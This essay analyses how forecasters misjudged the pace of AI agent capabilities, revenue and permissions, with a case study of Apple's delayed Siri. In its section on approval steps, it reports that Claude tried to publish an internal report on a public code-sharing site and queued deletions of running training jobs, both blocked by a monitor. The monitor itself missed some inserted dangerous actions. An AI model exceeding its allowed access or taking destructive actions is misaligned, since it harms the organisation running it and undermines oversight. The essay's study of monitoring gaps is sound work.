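| RE-Bench (machine learning research; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 44% |

Forecasters expected a gain of 35.5 points on OSWorld, about three quarters of the actual gain of 48.1. That share is uncertain because Epoch AI originally put the result at 66.3%, which would raise the share to 85%, and because most of the tasks changed in July 2025, partway through the forecast period. Forecasters who predicted high scores tended to see the tasks as engineering problems that more effort would solve, while those who predicted low scores thought the test needed visual skills that language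 models lacked. Epoch AI considers the second argument overstated, because an agent can do much of the test without using the graphical interface.

Twelve people answered the same question on Metaculus, *What will be the best performance on OSWorld by December 31st 2025?*, and their latest estimate of 71.9% was almost exactly right. But Metaculus users can revise their forecasts, and an agent had already reached about 70% by October 2025, so the estimate may not have required much foresight.

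The forecasters overestimated progress on SWE-bench Verified. They argued that companies were optimising their models for this test, and that scores on most tests rise quickly once they start to climb. Epoch AI thinks both arguments were sound, and is slightly puzzled that the best score stopped near 81%, because 87% of the problems were solved by at least one of the many models it ran. The starting value is also debatable. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open and reported a score of 71.7%, but AI Digest rejected that figure because it counted the best of five attempts. Starting from o3's score would make the overestimate look larger.

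These two tests are the closest to what agents do every day. Forecasters overestimated progress on the software test and underestimated it on the test of clicking and typing, so they were not generally too cautious.

The nearly perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. People who answered before the o3 announcement predicted a median score for the end of 2025 that o3 beat before the end of 2024. People who answered afterwards predicted too high a score, and the two errors offset each other enough that the combined forecast was close to the actual result.

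Cybench is the only test where forecasters discussed what companies would choose to do when explaining their forecasts. Many expected laboratories to avoid publishing high scores in computer security, because these would suggest that their models could carry out cyberattacks and would invite scrutiny. Epoch AI thinks they overrated this reluctance. This is the same kind of mistake as expecting companies to keep their models offline, though the evidence is limited because it comes from the few dozen people who explained their forecasts and concerns publishing scores rather than granting access. The survey materials also contributed to the forecasting error, since they gave the best existing score as 35% when a US government institute had already measured 45%.

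### The revenue forecast

Revenue surprised the forecasters most. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the companies reached almost twice that.

The forecasts were too low mainly because revenue grew almost fivefold, while many respondents assumed it would double or triple each year. The survey also used an old figure for OpenAI, from August 2024. Epoch AI estimates that the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion, but even tripling that gives only $19.2 billion. Some respondents may have confused annualised revenue with revenue for the whole year, which would be lower, but only two of the 33 who explained their forecasts had clearly done so.

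The respondents were also overconfident about revenue. They could give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, but only 58% of their revenue ranges did. For SWE-bench Verified, 87% of the ranges contained the result.

The revenue figures are only weak evidence that forecasters understood what models could do but failed to foresee how much people would pay once the models had tools. Claude Code's annualised revenue of $500 million in September 2025 was less than 2% of the laboratories' combined total for December. Other companies' agents also ran on these laboratories' models, but the total doesn't separate revenue from those agents from ordinary chatbot subscriptions.

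### Who answered the AI Digest survey

AI Digest recruited people mainly through X, its newsletter and its own contacts. Nearly three quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, but most of those had five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, compared with 2047 in the survey of researchers. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because AI Digest asked only about cognitive tasks, not physical work. Three quarters thought such machines had more than a 10% chance of leading to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction.

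The respondents followed AI closely and expected it to advance quickly, yet even they underestimated OSWorld scores and revenue. Most other people would presumably have been further off, but the survey can't confirm this because hardly anyone with a more sceptical view took part. There is also some evidence against it, since respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were slightly less accurate on the five tests than those who expected it later, though the difference could easily be due to chance.

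The survey also can't show what people expected in 2021 or 2022, when the decisions about browsing and code execution had not yet been made. By the time it opened, ChatGPT had been browsing the web for more than a year, and Anthropic's computer use feature had been available to developers for over a month.

### Experts, superforecasters and the use of AI at work

In a tournament held between June and October 2022, before ChatGPT's release, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 people to predict risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these subjects, and others were superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 38 questions with answers by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. In research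 published in September 2025, the institute also found that both groups had underestimated AI's progress on three tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

LEAP's panel is larger, with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public. The panel has made similar errors. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming test, to reach 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after that survey round closed. The experts also gave a 60% chance that AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and OpenAI's result on fluid flow came about a year after that forecast.

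The panel has done better at predicting how much people would use AI at work. One question was what share of US working hours would involve help from generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code). The experts' median forecasts were 4% for 2025, 8% for 2027 and 18% for 2030, according to Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2027?*, a market based on this question. The public expected 10% by 2030.

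Economists track this figure through a regular survey of American workers aged 18 to 64. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* reports that it rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. A straight line between the experts' forecasts for 2025 and 2027 would give about 6% for 2026, so their forecasts have been close so far.

The data can't yet show whether the experts or the public will be right about 2030. The share has been growing by roughly 30% a year, and at that rate it would reach 18% or slightly more by mid-2030, as the experts expect. If it instead rises by the same number of percentage points each year, it would reach about 12%, closer to the public's forecast. The figures also depend on workers' own estimates of their AI use.

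This measure suits chatbots better than agents because it counts only the hours in which a person is working with help from AI. If a worker spends ten minutes giving an agent a task and the agent then works through the night, the hours it works alone don't count. Agents with standing access to people's accounts could therefore do a lot of work while the share of assisted hours barely changed.

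## Why the pace was misjudged, and by whom

None of the big surveys included a question about when companies would let models browse, run code or use people's accounts, so nobody knows what most experts expected. The errors that can be dated come from a few individuals and from people who were forecasting something related, and some of them expected change too early while others expected it too late.

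Forecasters who were too early mostly overestimated how well agents would work. Altman thought agents might join the workforce in 2025, Radical Ventures expected web agents to go mainstream that year, and Ngo expected AI to beat any human at ten-minute office tasks by the end of the year.

Other forecasters expected progress to be slower than it was. In Kokotajlo's 2021 story, reliable online assistants arrive in 2026, a year after ChatGPT agent went on sale. AI researchers answering the 2023 survey expected AI to be able to build a website that takes payments about three years later than it could. AI Digest's forecasters underestimated progress in computer use and greatly underestimated revenue. The least accurate prediction was supposedly made by people who thought every careful laboratory would keep its AI cut off from the outside world, but nobody has named any of them.

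These errors have at least six plausible explanations, but most of them explain why access came quickly rather than why anyone got the timing wrong.

### Forecasters asked about capability

Forecasters who ignore how companies decide when to release a skill can be wrong in either direction. If they predict only what models will be able to do, and assume that companies will release each skill as soon as it exists, they will be too early whenever a company holds back. OpenAI had a model that could search the web in December 2021, but ChatGPT subscribers didn't get web search until 17 months later, in May 2023. Forecasters will be too late if they assume that companies will hold back for years and the companies release sooner.

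Forecasters' focus on capability explains why so few forecasts exist of what AI models would be permitted to do. AI Impacts told its respondents to ignore whether a laboratory would choose to do a task. Researchers who extrapolated from training runs had no reason to consider whether models would be given access to mail accounts.

AI Digest's survey offers an indirect test. If forecasters think hard about capability and less about what companies and customers do with it, they should predict test scores better than effects in the world. On the whole they did. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was close on four of the five tests, but that revenue was almost twice the forecast. Forecasters also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, and about 0.6% did. Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had less good data on such effects to extrapolate from.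 They would have had even less on permissions, which nobody had been tracking.

The individual forecasts fit this explanation badly. Kokotajlo, Patel and *AI 2027* all named things an assistant would have permission to do. When their dates were wrong, it was because models worked better or worse than predicted.

### Theorists pictured one careful builder

Karnofsky argued in 2012 that a programmer who let an unproven AI act in the world would be ignoring conventional wisdom. Even if nearly every programmer followed that wisdom, somebody would still let an unproven AI act. If each of *n* developers independently has a probability *p* of granting some kind of access in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 41% for five laboratories with a probability of 10% each, and over 99% for 5,000 developers with a probability of 0.1% each.

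Real developers watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent. The numbers still show why a typical developer's caution is a poor guide to when something will first happen.

If this explains the pace, outsiders should have granted access before the large companies did. They did so for some affordances. Auto-GPT came three and a half years before dots, and Open Interpreter ran model-written code on people's own computers, with internet access, about two years before Codex. But OpenAI and Microsoft brought browsing to the public, OpenAI brought memory, and Anthropic brought computer use, which needed a model trained to click in the right place.

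Outsiders also depend on a few suppliers. Staufer and colleagues found that nearly all of the 30 agents in their index ran on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. But those suppliers can't foresee everything that customers will build. *Position* (Goemans, Dan Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, points out that a scaffold, unlike a proprietary model, spreads freely once people know how to build it. One of its examples is a complicated scaffold that a Chinese state-sponsored group built around Claude Code in autumn 2025.

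Some theorists pictured more than one builder. Gwern and Sotala both wrote in 2016 that builders would differ in how much risk they accepted. Chalmers wrote mainly about what a responsible builder should do, as did Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom. These four gave no dates for when other builders would act differently, so there is no timing error to measure.

### A new tool needs no retraining

In December 2023 Davidson and colleagues estimated how cheaply developers could improve a finished model. They sorted the methods into five kinds: tools, prompts, scaffolds, ways of choosing among several answers, and better data for further training. Most of the methods improved test results by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have, and the extra training typically cost less than 1% of the original. They put the cost of the computation for training GPT-4 at about $50 million,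 so 1% would be $500,000, and the 0.01% they estimated for teaching a model to browse would be $5,000. They concluded that many more people could extend the best models than could afford to train one, possibly in ways nobody had anticipated.

The gains were uneven. Toolformer translated no better with access to a translation system. A method for looking up stored text was worth a 43-fold increase in computation on one collection of text and almost nothing on two others. Davidson and colleagues found much smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning when they checked it on newer models. Their measure also fails for the kinds of access that matter most here, because a model without a browser can't browse, however large it is.

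Later researchers made limited progress in forecasting such gains. A follow-up, *forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, concluded that the existing data were insufficient and that experiments were needed. Goemans and colleagues write that by 2026 ordinary tools were everywhere and added less as models became more broadly competent, while elaborate systems of agents and tools could gain more from a better model. They also note that further training after a model's initial training has become expensive since late 2024. Adding a tool is still cheap, but training a model to use tools reliably is not, so the 2023 figures no longer reflect what a good agent costs to make.

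If low cost set the pace, developers should have given models tools and permissions soon after the models were good enough to try. Auto-GPT, written by someone who ran a small video game company, appeared about two weeks after GPT-4. Outside forecasters also had little to notice in advance, because writing a description of a mail tool doesn't require buying thousands of chips. This is probably the best explanation for why people who watched training runs would have been surprised.

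It doesn't explain the three years between Auto-GPT and agents that could finish a job. In a 2023 test that Davidson and colleagues describe, agents could find a password in a set of files, but none could create a Bitcoin wallet. The cost of running a model mattered too, as it did for dots and for ChatGPT's memory.

### Competition and revenue rewarded release

Companies have been fairly open about the commercial case for removing limits. When Anthropic introduced auto mode for Claude Code, it called the existing approval prompts a safe default but said they meant "you can't kick off a large task and walk away". Anthropic later reported that, among its business customers, people using auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes. That figure is weak evidence of a benefit, because busy programmers may be more likely to choose auto mode, and more changes don't necessarily make better software.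 But by reporting it, Anthropic showed what it thought would persuade customers.

Customers were asking for fewer approval prompts. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer called Kai, whose colleagues hated approving every prompt but whose company thought skipping them was too dangerous. Kai, who said "I don't want to sit there and click approve all the time," had started building an automatic reviewer before Anthropic released one.

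The timing of launches also suggests rivalry. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic released personal agents within about six weeks in autumn 2026. OpenAI had left WebGPT unreleased for over a year, then announced plugins and browsing in early 2023, six weeks after Microsoft launched Bing Chat. The 2023 case is less clear, because Bing Chat ran on OpenAI's own model and Microsoft was its main investor.

Commercial pressure doesn't always speed up deployment. OpenAI withdrew browsing for twelve weeks in 2023 while Bing could still read the web. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, a looser setting, the default for individuals and small teams. It left the mode off at first for large companies, the customers with the most to spend, to give their administrators time to review the change.

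The theorists Gwern and Sotala had described these pressures years earlier, but the forecasters who answered AI Digest's survey may have underrated them when predicting test scores in computer security. Epoch AI thinks they also made slightly lower forecasts for OpenAI's rating of weapons risks because they expected companies to avoid scrutiny. They gave a 30% chance that this rating would rise from medium to high in 2025, and it did.

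### Approval steps let unreliable agents go on sale

A company can sell an unreliable agent if a person has to approve its actions, so anyone who assumes companies will wait for reliability will predict the product too late. Kokotajlo's date for working assistants, for example, was about right for when they became useful, but by then OpenAI had already sold two that often failed. The forecast in *AI 2027*, made after Operator's release, included approval for purchases and was right about the date.

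The approval steps probably gave less protection than they seemed to. The published totals from Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers imply this breakdown of the dangerous commands:

| | Automatic check blocked it | Automatic check allowed it |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The automatic check alone stopped 89.0% of the commands. Requiring the tester's approval as well would have raised this only to 89.6%, though a programmer with real files at risk would presumably have stopped more commands than the tester did.

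Many users had loosened the checks before Anthropic did. In June 2026, the share of users who had written rules to let some commands through was rising by about one percentage point a week. Gusto, which makes payroll software, adopted auto mode because its engineers, tired of prompts, were starting to turn the checks off altogether.

Anthropic then took auto mode from preview to default in less than five months, with general availability on 10 July 2026, as it noted in an update to its original announcement. In late October it began making auto mode the default in most of its other Claude apps.

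Claude was still not safe to leave alone at that point. Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode stopped among its own staff. In one, Claude could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In another, it queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of chips. Anthropic relaxed the approval step because it had another check to replace it, but that check also has gaps. When Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the check by inserting dangerous actions into real coding sessions, it missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements.

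Approval steps explain less about other products. ChatGPT's memory was on by default and saved notes without asking for approval. Auto-GPT had a continuous mode that ran without the user approving each step, and Staufer and colleagues found two browser agents that gave users no way to step in during a task. OpenAI has also kept the approval step for purchases.

### Known security flaws seldom delayed a release

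OpenAI released plugins and ChatGPT agent, and Anthropic released computer use, even though both companies already knew about prompt injection, which looked like a good reason to wait. By the end of 2025, Staufer and colleagues counted eight of 30 agents with known security incidents or reported concerns, and all eight were still publicly available.

One reason may be that nobody had a fix for prompt injection to wait for. A company can postpone a launch for a month to repair an ordinary bug, but David C of the National Cyber Security Centre thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix, so a company that insisted on one might never launch. Companies restricted their products instead, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT's first browser and code sandbox. Anyone who expected security problems to narrow the first releases was right, and the limits on those two tools lasted about two years.

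Few people seem to have predicted in writing that security would delay a particular product. Willison (2025) came close in March 2025, after Apple postponed a new version of its assistant, Siri, with a hunch that security was the cause. The new Siri would combine private data, the power to act, and messages from strangers. Willison had warned about this combination in personal assistants in November 2023, and in 2025 thought the problem was no nearer to a solution.

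When companies did pull back, it was usually for reasons unrelated to outside attackers. OpenAI withdrew browsing because of paywalled articles, and it dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over a safety problem with the model's own behaviour.

### Apple's delayed assistant

In June 2024 Apple demonstrated a Siri that could search a person's messages and email and take actions in other apps. For example, it could find a friend's message recommending a podcast and perhaps play the episode. Apple then delayed the release, and Craig Federighi, its head of software, explained why to Ulanoff (2025) in *This is what really happened with Siri and Apple Intelligence*. He said Apple had a first version working before the demonstration and expected to release it by December 2024, or by spring 2025 at the latest. Engineers spent months making it work with more apps, but it never became good enough, and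 that spring Apple moved to a different design.

Leaked remarks from an internal meeting give a rough idea of how far short it fell. The head of Siri told staff that the features worked properly between two-thirds and 80% of the time, and that competitors "might have launched them in this state or worse" (reported by Mark Gurman, quoted in Willison, 2025).

In early 2026 TechRadar's *Siri will officially become Apple’s biggest-ever embarrassment* (2026) reported another delay. On 8 June, two years after the first demonstration, Apple (2026) announced Siri AI and opened it to developers for testing, with a public beta due later in the year. Siri AI can find a hotel confirmation in an old email, draft a new email, or edit and share a set of photos. It runs on a custom version of Google's Gemini, according to The Next Web's *Apple finally ships its AI do-over* (2026).

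This history counts against the idea that access comes quickly because tools are easy to add. Apps could already describe their actions to Siri in a standard format, much as a tool description does for a language model. But getting Siri to choose and combine those actions reliably took a new design and, eventually, another company's model. Competition didn't speed up the release either, though it may have led Apple to announce the features sooner. Federighi said Apple showed them early because people wanted a complete picture of its plans for AI.

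Apple could have followed OpenAI's example and sold an unreliable assistant as a preview, with a person approving each step. Approval can stop Siri from sending the wrong message, but it can't help Siri find the right one, and an assistant that fails one request in four is annoying even when it does no harm. Apple would also have been putting the preview on the phones of people who had never asked to try an experiment, whereas Operator's first users had paid $200 a month to try one. Approval steps make an early release possible only if the company is willing to sell something that often fails.

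The point about many developers fits better. Apple decides how deeply any assistant can reach into an iPhone, so no programmer could do for Siri what Steinberger did with OpenClaw. Because one careful company was in control, access was delayed. But Apple could not keep agents away from its customers, and in September 2026 Muse was the most popular app in Apple's App Store.

Federighi's account and the leaked remarks both give quality as the reason for the delay. Security and quality overlap, since an assistant that obeys a stranger's email is also a poor-quality assistant, but nothing Apple has said supports Willison's hunch that prompt injection caused the delay.

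The delay in Europe has a different cause. Apple said Siri AI would not be available at first on iPhones and iPads in the European Union, although people there could use it on a Mac. The assistant was evidently good enough to release on the Mac, so its quality can't explain why Apple kept it off iPhones and iPads. Stan (2026), in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*, reports Apple's explanation that regulators had rejected all of the company's proposals under the Digital Markets Act, a law meant to open the largest technology platforms to competitors. Siri AI was also waiting on regulatory requirements in China. None of the six explanations covers regulation, and a forecaster who ignored it would have predicted access too early for hundreds of millions of people.

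Apple's managers also got their own date wrong by at least a year, even though they knew the design, the staff and the test results. Outsiders who missed by about a year, as Kokotajlo did when forecasting in 2021, did not do badly by comparison.

### Was the pace misjudged at all?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still doubt that there is much to explain, because some of the people who seem to have foreseen it made predictions that could hardly fail. Beren Millidge predicted that immediate connection to the internet would be the default for artificial general intelligence, but Microsoft had just connected Bing, so Millidge was partly describing what had already happened. People also disagree about what would count as artificial general intelligence. The LessWrong commenter who said in 2010 that nobody would keep such machines permanently restrained deserves more credit for writing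 so early. But neither prediction gave a date, so neither could be wrong about the timing.

Luck and selective memory also make successful forecasters look more skilled than they are. If 100 people each made ten predictions, each with an even chance of coming true, about five or six people would get at least eight right by chance, and readers would remember them. Kokotajlo's story is harder to dismiss as luck, because a prediction that software would compare prices and buy a USB stick has much less than an even chance of being right by accident. But it is still one story, and it became famous after much of it had come true.

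Surveys don't have this problem, because the organisers record everyone's answers in advance, and AI Digest's forecasters did not consistently underestimate test scores.

The sceptic's best point is that release came well before useful adoption. Few people kept using plugins, and ChatGPT agent lost most of its weekly users within months. Someone who said in 2023 that AI agents would not do much for ordinary people before 2026 was roughly right, even if they did not foresee that OpenAI would start selling one in January 2025. Patel, quoted by Epoch AI, makes the general point that models become more impressive as fast as optimists about AI progress predict, but more useful only as fast as pessimists predict.

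Epoch AI thinks most of the survey results support Patel, but that the laboratories' revenue may be an exception. Customers increased their spending almost fivefold in a year, which they don't usually do for something that is merely impressive. Programmers in particular were paying for agents that could edit their files and run commands, while hardly anyone was using an agent to book a holiday.
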